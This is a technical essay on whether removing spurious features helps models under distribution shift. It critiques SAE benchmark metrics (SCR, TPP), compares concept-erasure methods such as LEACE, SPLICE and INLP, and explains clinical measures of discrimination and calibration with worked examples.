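To answer that, Chanin needed SAEs of known quality. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so he used artificial activations, each a weighted sum of features from a known list of 16,384. He trained 35 SAEs on these activations without using the list. He then matched the latents' directions to the true features and used the average similarity to measure each SAE's quality.

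Each spurious correlation removal (SCR) task pairs two features, one as the target and the other as the spurious cue. The biased probe is trained only on examples that have both features or neither, such as biographies of male professors and female nurses.

The table combines the SCR results. The first two columns of results come from the five repeated runs, the third from the four SAEs tracked through training, and the last from the 35 SAEs with known quality. The correlation compares rankings, so 1 would mean that SCR puts the SAEs in the right order and −1 that it reverses the order.

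| Latents ablated (N) | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | SAEs whose score fell during training | Correlation with true quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 | 2 of 4 | +0.65 |
| 50 | 0.349 | 0.063 | 4 of 4 | −0.31 |
| 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 | 4 of 4 | −0.64 |

SCR is a rough guide to SAE quality when N = 10, but better SAEs tend to get lower scores when N is 50 or more. Even at N = 10, a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

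One possible reason is that SCR always ablates N latents, regardless of how many represent the cue. If N is 10 and a perfect SAE represents the cue with one latent, the other nine ablations can only remove something else, possibly including information about the target. An SAE that spreads the cue over ten latents wouldn't have this problem. The same explanation would also fit the negative correlations at large N, where the test removes far more than it needs to.

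The result also depends on details that have nothing to do with the SAE. When Chanin changed the number of examples the probe processes per training step from 16, the default, to 64, the correlation at N = 10 fell from 0.79 to 0.54. (These figures are for a slightly larger set, which includes the perfect SAE and some deliberately damaged ones.)

He also repeated the test on three variations of the artificial data and got correlations of 0.90, 0.30 and −0.10. He considers this range too wide to be noise, but each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the range is weak evidence that SCR fails on some kinds of data.

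TPP had almost no correlation with quality at N = 10 (−0.03). At N = 500 the correlation was 0.60, but it was higher, 0.71, on tasks about rarer features that the SAEs had been too small to learn, so TPP was measuring something other than how well an SAE had learned those features. *SAEBench* reports another odd TPP result, in which SAEs scored higher on a language model with random weights than on the trained version of the same model. It cautions that the two scores are hard to compare because probes start from a lower accuracy on the random model.

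### How strong is the case against SCR?

The case against SCR is strongest at large N, where few people use it. SAEBench uses N = 20 for its main results and had already noted that its comparisons between SAE designs no longer held at N = 500. In the audit, SCR's correlation with true quality stayed positive up to N = 20 but was negative at N = 50, even though SAEBench considered results similar for any N from 5 to 50. The evidence supports using SCR at N = 10 or 20 to detect large differences between SAEs, whereas Chanin advises avoiding it altogether.

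The audit's repeated runs covered only four SAEs from three families of language models, and the noise varied by up to about a factor of two between them. The training experiments used only Gemma-2-2B, with one training run for each of the four very different SAEs. The artificial data may also differ from real activations in ways that affect the scores. SAEBench's other developers do not appear to have published a reply.

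Researchers have kept using both SCR and TPP. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) studied whether an SAE still works after developers delete some of the language model's weights to reduce the compute needed to run it. They described four SAEBench tests, including these two, as sufficient to detect every relevant failure, and used N = 10.

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, used SCR and TPP as supporting evidence on models trained repeatedly on their own output. For the smaller of their two models, SCR showed damage at most values of N, while TPP stayed near zero or changed sign. They suggest that different tests capture different properties of an SAE. That may be true, but noise in TPP would produce the same disagreement.

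Other ways of judging latents have similar problems. One common method uses a language model to describe each latent, then scores how well the description predicts when the latent is active. Heap et al. (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found similar scores for SAEs on trained and random language models. A clear description is therefore poor evidence that a latent plays a part in anything the model has learned. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that choices in the scoring procedure, taken together, affected these scores more than the SAE's design did.

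### From a higher score to a claim about new data

A removal score has to be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when repeated, and valid, meaning that it measures what researchers think it measures. SCR with N = 500 is fairly reliable, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the average score, but it tended to rank the artificial SAEs in the wrong order. Averaging over more runs would not correct that order.

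Suppose a new SAE scores 0.25 with N = 10 and the old one scores 0.174. The gap is more than twice the smallest reliable difference, so rerunning the benchmark on the same two SAEs would probably reproduce it. The correlation of 0.65 on artificial data makes it plausible, though far from certain, that the new SAE is better at separating a spurious cue from real evidence. But SCR tests only a constructed shift, so even a perfectly reliable and valid score wouldn't show that the removal helps on text from another source.

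## When should removing a feature help in a new setting, and when should it hurt?

Removing a spurious feature takes away information that was useful on the training data. Whether this helps in a new setting depends on how often the feature still indicates the right answer there and on how good the remaining evidence is.

### A classifier with two cues

Suppose a classifier learns in one setting, the source, and is then used in a new one, the target. Half of all cases are positive, and the classifier sees two yes/no cues. The core cue is what the task is about, and it matches the label 80% of the time in both settings. The spurious cue matches the label 90% of the time in the source and a share q of the time in the target. The cues are independent given the label, so an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely.

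When the cues conflict in the source, the odds that the spurious cue is the right one are

(0.9 × 0.2) : (0.1 × 0.8) = 9 : 4

The best source classifier therefore always gives the answer indicated by the spurious cue, even when the core cue conflicts with it. Its accuracy is 90% in the source and q in the target. Removing the spurious cue leaves only the core cue, which gives 80% accuracy everywhere.

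| q in the target | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 (same as source) | 90% | 80% | −10 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 0.5 (correlation broken) | 50% | 80% | +30 |
| 0.1 (correlation reversed) | 10% | 80% | +70 |

Removal costs 10 points in the source and helps only where q is below 80%. (At exactly 80% the accuracy stays the same, although the original classifier's probabilities would be too confident.)

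The same reasoning works for any removal. Let L be the number of points lost on cases where the cue matches the label, and G the number gained on cases where it doesn't. Removal helps if

q < G / (G + L)

In the example, accuracy on matching cases falls from 100% to 80%, and accuracy on the others rises from 0% to 80%. So L is 20, G is 80 and the break-even point is 0.8.

Removing the feature raises worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80% for every value of q, even in the source, where it lowers overall accuracy. A developer may still want that trade, but a better worst-group score doesn't show that the average patient in a new hospital will benefit.

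The break-even point also depends on how much other evidence the classifier has. Suppose it has a second core cue that is also right 80% of the time and independent of the others. When both core cues agree, they outweigh the spurious cue by 16 to 9. The spurious cue therefore only decides the 32% of cases in which the core cues conflict, and accuracy before removal is 0.64 + 0.32q. After removal, the classifier has to guess in those cases, so its accuracy is 80%. Removal then helps only if q is below 0.5, which means the spurious cue is wrong more often than right.

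### Why a broken correlation favors removal

Most tests of feature removal break the correlation (q = 0.5) or reverse it. In the first example, either change guarantees a gain of at least 30 points. Such a test measures G and L well, but its designer chose q, so it can't show whether removal would help at a real hospital.

In the SHIFT experiment on professors and nurses, whether removing features helps depends on how many of the biographies fit the stereotype. Without retraining, SHIFT lost 6.8 points on biographies that fit it and gained 60 points on the others. If those changes carried over to a new collection of biographies, SHIFT would help whenever fewer than about 90% of the people in it fit the stereotype. The balanced test set fixed that share at 50%, but in any other collection it has to be measured.

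Standard benchmarks rarely combine a spurious correlation with a new setting. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that two popular benchmarks, Waterbirds (birds on artificial backgrounds) and CelebA (celebrities' hair color), contain a spurious correlation but no unseen setting. WILDS-FMOW, a benchmark of satellite images, tests on images taken several years later than the training images, but the correlation in the training data isn't reversed in the test images.

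*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) compared ordinary training with methods designed to carry over to new settings, using clinical data with artificial shifts. These methods were clearly better only when the spurious correlation was extreme. In that case, ordinarily trained models relied completely on the cue and did worse than chance once the correlation was flipped. Even then, the special methods did far worse than a model trained without the cue. The two examples above suggest that the methods helped little under moderate correlations because a cue that only settles close cases does limited harm until it is usually wrong.

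Hospital records can supply a real value of q. A study by He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays from one New Zealand hospital. A chest drain appears in 1,253 of the 3,196 images with a collapsed lung (39%) and in 170 of the 16,041 others (1%). With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the presence or absence of a drain would match the diagnosis in 69% of cases. In the constructed experiment by Fel and colleagues, the corresponding share was 100% in training and 50% in testing.

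Sometimes the intended use determines q. If doctors want to find collapsed lungs that nobody has treated yet, no patient has a drain. The cue "no drain, so healthy" then predicts that every patient is healthy, which is right exactly half the time when labels are balanced, so q is 0.5. This is a better argument for removing the drain feature than a good score on a rebalanced test set. It doesn't apply to a cue like the scanner model, whose link to disease depends on how each hospital assigns patients to scanners.

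### Three reasons why results vary between clinics

Van Calster and colleagues give three reasons why a clinical model performs differently from place to place: patient populations vary, measurements vary, and both change over time. Any of these can change q as well as the accuracy of the core cue, which stayed at 80% in the example.

Patient populations differ even between clinics that admit patients by the same rules. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumors at 17 centers in 7 countries. At specialist cancer centers, 26% of patients had a malignant tumor, compared with 10% at other centers, and mean age in the nine largest centers ranged from 43 to 56. Models also rank patients less well when the patients resemble each other, even if the models use no spurious features. For 104 models of cardiovascular disease, the median c-statistic was 0.76 in the development data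 and 0.64 in external data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the external figure to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from a more uniform group of patients.

Noisier measurements can make a legitimate cue less predictive. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (*Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, 2022) simulated a single-predictor model and made the predictor noisier at the clinics using the model. The AUC fell from 0.74 to as low as 0.58. Adding a constant error to every measurement hardly affected the AUC, though it made the predicted risks wrong on average. Labels can also vary between experts. In one of Van Calster and colleagues' examples, seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52.

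Removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when the spurious correlation has weakened, because noisier measurements can make the core cue less reliable too. Suppose older equipment at a new hospital lowers the core cue's accuracy from 80% to 65%, while the spurious cue's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. The original classifier, which follows the spurious cue, gets 70% right there, while the edited one, which follows the core cue, gets 65%.

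Patients and practices at the same hospital change over time. Van Calster and colleagues discuss kidney-injury models at US veterans' hospitals, where the share of admitted patients who developed the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% between 2003 and 2012, while patients became older and took more medication. Using a model can also change the data. If a model's warnings lead doctors to treat high-risk patients earlier, some of the predicted events never happen, and a link learned from untreated patients no longer holds.

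For these reasons, a value of q from one hospital is weak evidence of its value at another. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, write that testing at a single center doesn't directly show how well a model transfers, because places differ in their patients, baseline risk and the effects of the predictors.

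An average over several hospitals can also hide harm. Suppose q is 0.9 at seven hospitals and 0.5 at three. In the two-cue example, removal raises average accuracy by 2 points but lowers accuracy by 10 points at each of the first seven. A health service might accept that trade, but a doctor at one of those seven would have good reason not to install the edited model.

### What is left after removal?

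Removing spurious cues can't help much if the model has learned little else, as with the hip-fracture network mentioned earlier. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained that network on 17,587 X-rays from Mount Sinai, of which only 572 showed a fracture.

The fracture model's c-statistic dropped from 0.78 to 0.67 and then to 0.52 on smaller test sets that paired each fracture image with an image from a similar patient without a fracture. Matching on a variable makes it useless for telling the two groups apart, much like setting q to 0.5 for many cues at once. With randomly chosen controls the c-statistic was 0.77, so the sampling alone didn't lower it much. Matching on age and sex alone gave 0.76, so most of the drop to 0.67 came from adding the other patient variables. Matching on hospital variables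 as well gave 0.52 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58).

Some of the drop to 0.67 may come from the scanner cue. The researchers had not yet matched on scanner, but matching on symptoms also happened to even out the fracture rates on the two most common scanners.

The final figure is clearer, because the network could not detect fractures once all these cues were useless. Badgeley and colleagues also predicted fractures from the hospital variables alone, without the image, and got 0.89. Removing all the patient and hospital cues from this network would reduce it to chance. By the break-even rule, that would hurt at any hospital where those cues, taken together, still predict fractures better than chance.

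The same test gave a very different result for a network built in Australia. Its c-statistic was 0.99 with both random and matched controls, although the researchers had fewer variables to match on. It had about twice as many training images as the Mount Sinai network and a fracture rate of 12% instead of 3%. It also cropped each image to the hip joint and kept far more detail. Badgeley and colleagues think these differences may explain why it learned to detect fractures. A developer of the Mount Sinai network would probably gain more from such changes than from ablation.

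### Features that are partly causal

Some features are linked to the label by biology as well as by a hospital's practices. Breast cancer is much more common in women than in men, and hip fractures are more common in older people and people with low body weight. These links hold at almost any hospital, so q stays high and removing the feature usually lowers accuracy. Adding patient data to the Mount Sinai images raised the c-statistic from 0.78 to 0.86.

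There can still be a reason to remove such a feature. A doctor who reads a fracture score already knows the patient's age and whether she fell. If the score also reflects those facts, the doctor unknowingly counts them twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with patient data as if the two were independent. The combined score reached 0.84, slightly worse than the 0.86 from a model that learned from both together. Double counting therefore did some harm, but the combined score was still better than either source alone.

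Ideally, an intervention would remove the unreliable part of a feature and keep the rest. Holstege and colleagues tried this with gender in language models. "Waitress" refers to a woman by definition, while "nurse" only suggests one by stereotype. Their method, SPLICE, prevents linear classifiers from detecting the stereotype in the model's activations while preserving the activations' covariance with factual gender.

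In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase on a scale of male stereotypes originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59. SPLICE reduced this factor to 0.79 and LEACE reduced it to 0.85, both close to 1, which would mean no effect. A one-unit increase in factual maleness originally multiplied the odds by 15.7. LEACE reduced this factor to 12.1, whereas SPLICE increased it to 24.3. In Llama 3 8B, SPLICE reduced the factual effect from 19.0 to 13.4, while LEACE reduced it to 7.7. SPLICE kept more of the factual signal than LEACE in both models, but it also changed that signal.

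This advantage can disappear if developers retrain the classifier. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained without regularization (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after SPLICE as after LEACE. He and colleagues found that the two methods differed by at most 0.009 for retrained linear classifiers on the chest X-rays.

### Removal that damages a clean classifier

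Removing a feature can hurt a model even if the model never used it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma tested this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They trained classifiers on data in which the spurious property never varied, so it could not help predict the label. Then they applied INLP, which uses repeated probing and projection, to remove the property. A good removal method should not change such a classifier.

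In one task, the classifier had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words like "never" were the spurious property. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. On two tasks with tweets, it fell below 60%.

Removing a feature found by a probe can hurt because the probe uses any information that helps predict its label, including correlated features. For example, if activations have only two dimensions, one for profession and one for gender, and most professors in the data are men, a gender probe may point diagonally, partly along the profession axis. Deleting that diagonal direction leaves a single dimension that mixes profession and gender. A classifier that previously used only profession then uses some gender information too.

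Stopping the removal early doesn't avoid the problem. Kumar and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which a classifier had to detect number words. Sentence length was the spurious property, and it agreed with the label in 80% of examples. When accuracy first dropped, which is when a developer would normally stop, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before the intervention.

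This also weakens amnesic probing, which treats a drop in accuracy after removing a feature as evidence that the model relied on it. Here accuracy dropped even for classifiers that had not relied on the feature, so running the same removal on a clean classifier is a useful control.

### Removing too much and too little at once

Newer methods avoid some of these errors, but He et al. found that LEACE can remove useful information while leaving some of the target information in place. They used it to erase chest-drain information from an X-ray model's activations, then trained a new linear classifier to detect collapsed lungs. The AUROC for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the activations still predicted the presence of a drain with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870.

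The results for treated and untreated patients show what went wrong. The table gives the AUROC for telling each group of sick patients from healthy patients without a drain.

| Activations | Sick, with drain | Sick, without drain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.949 | 0.886 |
| After LEACE | 0.614 | 0.808 |
| After erasing within each diagnosis | 0.887 | 0.854 |

Most patients with drains are sick, so once LEACE has equalized the averages for patients with and without drains, linear disease scores for patients with drains must be lower than they otherwise would be. As a result, the drain misleads the classifier, where before it had helped. Detection also got worse for untreated patients, the group that removing the drain feature was supposed to help.

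An alternative from He and colleagues removes the difference between drain and no drain separately among the sick and among the healthy. This recovered about three quarters of the lost AUROC and left the drain about as readable as LEACE did. It was still slightly worse than removing nothing for untreated patients, and it requires labels for both the drain and the disease. On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, it had an advantage only when the two attributes were strongly associated. All these tests used images from the same source as the training data, so they measure the side effects of removal but don't show how the classifiers would do at another hospital.

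*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) shows that some SAE latents also respond to several concepts, so setting them to zero removes useful information too. It proposes suppressing a latent strongly only at activation levels that clearly indicate the unwanted concept.

Removing information that nonlinear classifiers can recover is harder still. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that earlier nonlinear methods left gender partly recoverable within each profession in the Bias in Bios dataset. Their method trains a series of networks that gradually reduce any statistical dependence on the unwanted property. At the same level of erasure, it lost less task information than earlier methods, and it lost even less on activations from more capable language models.

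No method can completely remove a feature and keep the information it shares with the task. In an experiment on artificial data, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) increased the overlap between an unwanted concept and one useful variable. As the overlap grew, the useful variable became steadily harder to recover, while two unrelated variables remained almost perfectly readable. The concept stayed unreadable throughout. When the overlap is strong, a developer has to choose between removing the feature completely and keeping full accuracy.

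### Accuracy lost after a perfect removal

Removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when it leaves the other features intact and the core features fully determine the answer. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this with a model that has more features than training examples.

Let the true answer be y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are core features, and let the spurious feature be s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many weights fit this example, and training is assumed to pick the smallest ones, as measured by the sum of their squares. Without s, the model learns

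ŷ = 2z₁

With s, it splits the weight equally and learns

ŷ = z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂

The training example gives no information about the weight on z₂, which should be 2. The model sets this weight to 0 without s and to α with s, so keeping s is better when α is between 0 and 4 and worse when α is outside that range. The spurious feature adds no information that z₁ and z₂ lack, but it changes the weight the model gives z₂.

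Khani and Liang found similar losses in neural networks trained on 1,000 labeled images. One network identified the left of two handwritten digits. The spurious feature was the right digit, which matched it in about 90% of images. The other network predicted whether a celebrity wore lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Removing the feature lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1% for digits and from 83.5% to 82.5% for lipstick. But for the small group who wore earrings and no lipstick, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1%.

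Their results by group make it possible to calculate break-even points. "Matching" means that the spurious cue agrees with the label.

| Removed feature | Accuracy on matching cases | Accuracy on other cases | Removal helps if matching share is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious cue (two-cue example) | 100% → 80% | 0% → 80% | 80% |
| Gender (SHIFT) | 99.3% → 92.5% | 24.5% → 84.5% | 90% |
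| Right-hand digit | 96.6% → 94.8% | 53.4% → 64.1% | 86% |
| Earrings | 87.6% → 82.5% | 74.7% → 82.4% | 60% |

In the celebrity photographs, the presence of earrings matched the presence of lipstick for 68% of people, above the break-even point of 60%. Removing the earring feature caused a loss of 1 point on these photographs, but would have produced a gain of about 1 point on a balanced test set.

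Removing one spurious feature can also increase a model's reliance on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair color from the lipstick classifier, accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%, because the classifier relied more on earrings. Someone who tested only for hair color would have missed this drop.

More data reduces these losses. In the digit task, the gap between the two models shrank as the number of labeled images grew. Unlabeled images helped too. Khani and Liang used the original model to label 50,000 of them, then trained a model without the spurious feature on those images and the originally labeled ones. For lipstick, this brought overall accuracy back to 83.2% and kept accuracy for people with only earrings at 58.7%. The unlabeled photographs came from the same collection, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether accuracy would also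 recover on photographs from elsewhere.

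## Why must calibration be checked as well as discrimination?

The break-even points above are based on counts of right and wrong answers, so they depend only on whether each prediction falls above or below 50%. Doctors often need the probability itself. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a doctor who suggests a biopsy when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%. If a model ranks patients perfectly but predicts twice their true risk, the doctor will suggest biopsies for men whose true risk is only 5%. Removing a spurious feature changes both the ranking and the probabilities, and can improve one while damaging the other.

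### How to measure ranking and calibration

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) compares 32 performance measures. A few of them are enough to judge the removal of a feature. Let pᵢ be the predicted probability for case i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the case is positive and 0 if it is negative.

The c-statistic looks at every pair made up of one positive and one negative case:

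c = (pairs where the positive case has the higher p + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The c-statistic, which measures discrimination, uses only the order of the predictions. If someone divided every prediction of an ovarian-cancer model by 100, the c-statistic would stay the same, but the predicted risks would be too low to justify advanced surgery even for women who almost certainly have cancer.

The observed-to-expected ratio checks the average level of the predictions:

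O:E = Σyᵢ / Σpᵢ

An observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio below 1 means that the predictions are too high on average. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a ratio of 1 is weak evidence of good calibration. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) used data from 38,642 patients to test a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. The model's O:E ratio was 1.01, but its high predictions were much too high.

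The calibration intercept and slope use log odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)). This is 0 for a probability of 50%, about 2.2 for 90% and about −2.2 for 10%. A researcher fits two logistic regressions to the new data:

actual log odds = a + L

actual log odds = a′ + bL

The intercept a should be 0, and a negative value means that the predictions are too high on average. The slope b should be 1, and a value below 1, such as the heart-attack model's 0.72, means that the predictions are too close to 0% or 100%. An error that shifts all the log odds by the same amount does not change the slope, but Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that 30 of 40 papers interpreted the slope as a measure of calibration.

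A calibration curve plots the observed share of positive cases against the predicted probability, so it shows which predicted probabilities are wrong. The heart-attack model's predictions were accurate up to about 15% and too high above 20%. Many researchers plot only ten points, one for each tenth of the patients. For this model, nine of those points fell below 20%, which left only one for the whole region where the predictions were too high. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend a smoothed curve fitted to the individual patients' data.

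The expected calibration error (ECE), which is popular in machine learning, sorts cases into groups by their predictions and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (N_g / N) × |p̄_g − ȳ_g|

Here N_g is the number of cases in group g, p̄_g is their average prediction and ȳ_g is the share that are positive. ECE depends on how the cases are grouped and doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low. Chance also keeps it above zero even when the predictions are the true probabilities. When Van Calster and colleagues tested such predictions on simulated datasets of 1,000 cases, the average ECE was 0.033.

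The Brier score is the average squared error:

Brier = (1/N) Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and both good ranking and good calibration reduce it. The score alone can't show which of the two is poor. It also depends on how common positive cases are. Predicting the overall rate for every patient scores 0.25 when half are positive and 0.09 when 10% are, so Brier scores from different hospitals are hard to compare.

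### What removal repairs in the two-cue example

In the two-cue example, the core cue is right 80% of the time and the spurious cue is right 90% of the time in the source. When both are positive, the odds are 4 × 9 = 36 to 1, so the source classifier gives the positive class a probability of 97%. When they conflict, it gives 69% to the spurious cue's answer.

Now suppose the spurious cue is right only half the time in the target (q = 0.5), so it carries no information there. When the cues agree, their shared answer has a true probability of 80%, and the classifier is 17 points too confident in it. When they conflict, the spurious cue's answer has a true probability of 20%, and the classifier is 49 points too confident in it. With the spurious cue removed, the classifier correctly gives the positive class a probability of 80% after a positive core cue and 20% after a negative one.

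| Classifier and setting | c-statistic | O:E | Intercept | Slope | ECE | Brier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, source | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Original, q = 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.296 |
| Spurious cue removed, q = 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Spurious cue removed, 10% positive | 0.80 | 0.28 | −2.20 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.160 |
| Removed and recalibrated, 10% positive | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.075 |

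In the second row, the O:E ratio shows no sign of the problem because the classifier overestimates the risk of everyone with a positive spurious cue and underestimates everyone else's by the same amount. Its Brier score of 0.296 is worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% for everyone.

The break-even point also depends on the measure. Removal improves accuracy when q is below 80%, the Brier score when q is below about 75%, and the c-statistic when q is below 67%. The original classifier's yes/no answers don't depend on the core cue, but its probabilities do, and accuracy doesn't measure that. When q is 70%, removal raises accuracy by 10 points but makes the ranking worse.

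Good calibration on average can also hide errors in subgroups. In the source, the classifier without the spurious cue assigns an 80% probability to everyone with a positive core cue, and 80% of them are positive. But the share is 97% among those whose spurious cue is also positive and 31% among the rest. Van Calster and colleagues consider calibration for every combination of predictors practically unachievable, and mention separate calibration curves for subgroups as a compromise. For a removal claim, the obvious subgroups are cases with and without the removed feature. Subgroup error rates cannot replace these curves, because making those rates fairer can worsen calibration in X-ray models.

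### When positive cases become rarer

Suppose next that the share of positive cases falls from 50% to 10%, while the core cue stays right 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 people, 100 are positive, and 80 of those have a positive cue. So do 180 of the 900 others. The true probability after a positive cue is therefore

80 / (80 + 180) = 31%

The classifier still predicts an 80% chance of a positive case after a positive cue. After a negative cue it predicts 20%, but the true rate is 2.7%. It predicts 356 positive cases in total, more than three times the actual 100. Its c-statistic is still 0.80 and its calibration slope 1, so a researcher who reported only those two numbers would see nothing wrong.

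The remedy is recalibration, which adjusts the predictions to data from the new setting. When only the share of positive cases has changed, it is enough to add a constant to the log odds:

ln(new odds / old odds) = ln((0.1 / 0.9) / (0.5 / 0.5)) = −2.20

This turns 80% into 31% and 20% into 2.7%. If the predictions are also too extreme, logistic recalibration replaces L with a′ + bL, where the intercept a′ and slope b are fitted to the new data. Machine learning researchers call nearly the same method Platt scaling. Neither version changes the order of the predictions as long as b is positive, so neither can improve the c-statistic.

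The correction can be very large for models trained on rebalanced data. *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk* describes a model that predicts the risk of low blood sodium in older adults, trained with four controls for each case. About 0.11% of the validation cohort had the condition, so the formula above shifts the log odds by about −5.4, which turns a prediction of 20% into 0.11%. Researchers who train or tune an edited classifier on a balanced set face the same problem when they use its probabilities elsewhere.

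Removing a spurious feature can't correct for a change in how common the disease is. Recalibration can, but it can't make a classifier stop following a useless cue. At q = 0.5, logistic recalibration lowers the original classifier's predicted risks from 97% and 69% to 72% and 55%, while the true risks are 80% and 20%. The c-statistic stays at 0.65.

### Why accuracy doesn't measure calibration

If a classifier gave 99% and 1% instead of 80% and 20%, every answer would stay on the same side of 50%. Accuracy and worst-group accuracy would not change, although the new probabilities would be badly overconfident.

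Correcting a classifier's probabilities can also lower its worst-group accuracy. In the setting with 10% positive cases, recalibration puts both predictions (31% and 2.7%) below 50%, so the classifier now labels everyone negative. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, and worst-group accuracy falls from 80% to 0%. Both changes result from using a 50% cutoff, which makes sense only if a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad.

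Using a cutoff that doctors would choose doesn't solve this. Van Calster and colleagues call a measure proper if, on average, no set of predictions can score better than the true probabilities. By this definition, accuracy is proper only at a cutoff of 50%. In their simulation, with a cutoff of 10%, the true probabilities had an accuracy of 40.8%. A model with deliberately distorted probabilities reached 73.7%, although its Brier score was worse than that of a constant prediction.

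Net benefit takes the costs of errors into account. For a decision to treat everyone whose predicted risk is at least t, it is

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t / (1 − t)

TP is the number of people treated who have the disease, FP is the number treated who don't, and N is the total number of people. The threshold t sets how many unnecessary treatments are acceptable for each useful one. At t = 10%, a doctor accepts nine, so each unnecessary treatment cancels a ninth of the benefit of a useful one. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0, and a useful model must have a higher net benefit than both treating nobody and treating everyone.

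In the example with 10% positive cases, the classifier without the spurious cue predicts a risk of at least 20% for everyone. A doctor who treats patients above a 10% threshold therefore treats everybody, and the net benefit is 0.1 − 0.9/9 = 0, which is no better than treating nobody. Recalibration leaves the model's ranking unchanged, but the doctor then treats only people with a positive cue, and the net benefit rises to 0.08 − 0.18/9 = 0.06.

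Real data from 894 women with ovarian tumors show how far accuracy and net benefit can diverge. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model used before surgery to estimate the risk that a tumor is malignant. It ranked the women well, with a c-statistic of 0.911, but underestimated their risk, with an observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio of 1.23. Logistic recalibration brought the O:E ratio to 1.00 and improved the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118, but accuracy at the usual 10% threshold fell from 79.4% to 69.1%.

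By my calculation from the published rates, the recalibrated model flagged 13 more of the malignant tumors and 105 more of the benign ones. At nine to one those changes almost cancel out, and net benefit barely moved, from 0.443 to 0.444. Accuracy counts all 118 changes equally, so it drops sharply. (The researchers recalibrated and tested on the same women, which guarantees the perfect O:E ratio. A fair test would use separate patients.)

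Net benefit is also incomplete, because it ignores errors that don't move a prediction across the threshold. Sometimes those errors don't matter. Riley and colleagues consider the heart-attack model potentially useful despite its calibration slope of 0.72. It was well calibrated for risks between 5% and 10%, where they expect the treatment decisions to lie, and its errors at high risks would probably change few decisions.

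Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the c-statistic, a calibration plot, net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds, and the distribution of predictions for positive and negative cases. The journal version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), still recommends all four. For a removal study I would add the Brier score, which is proper and makes it easy to compare two models on the same cases.

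### Clinical models whose probabilities drifted

Models often still rank patients well when their predicted probabilities have become inaccurate. For example, the seven kidney-injury models from US veterans' hospitals kept c-statistics of around 0.75 through 2012, while all of them overestimated the risk.

Van Calster and colleagues describe this overestimation as growing over time for every model. But in the original study, *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), it grew for the regression models and stayed small and stable for the random forest (which averages many decision trees) and the neural network. So the type of model affects how well calibration holds up over time, even when the models' c-statistics hold up equally well.

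Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, found the same pattern in models of death within 30 days of admission. Overestimation increased as the event rate declined, much as in the two-cue example when positive cases became rarer. The changing event rate didn't explain everything, because the kidney-injury models also diverged when the links between predictors and outcome changed.

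The drift was larger for EuroSCORE, a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report results from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011:

| | Start of period | End of period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed mortality | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Average predicted mortality | 5.6% | 7.6% |

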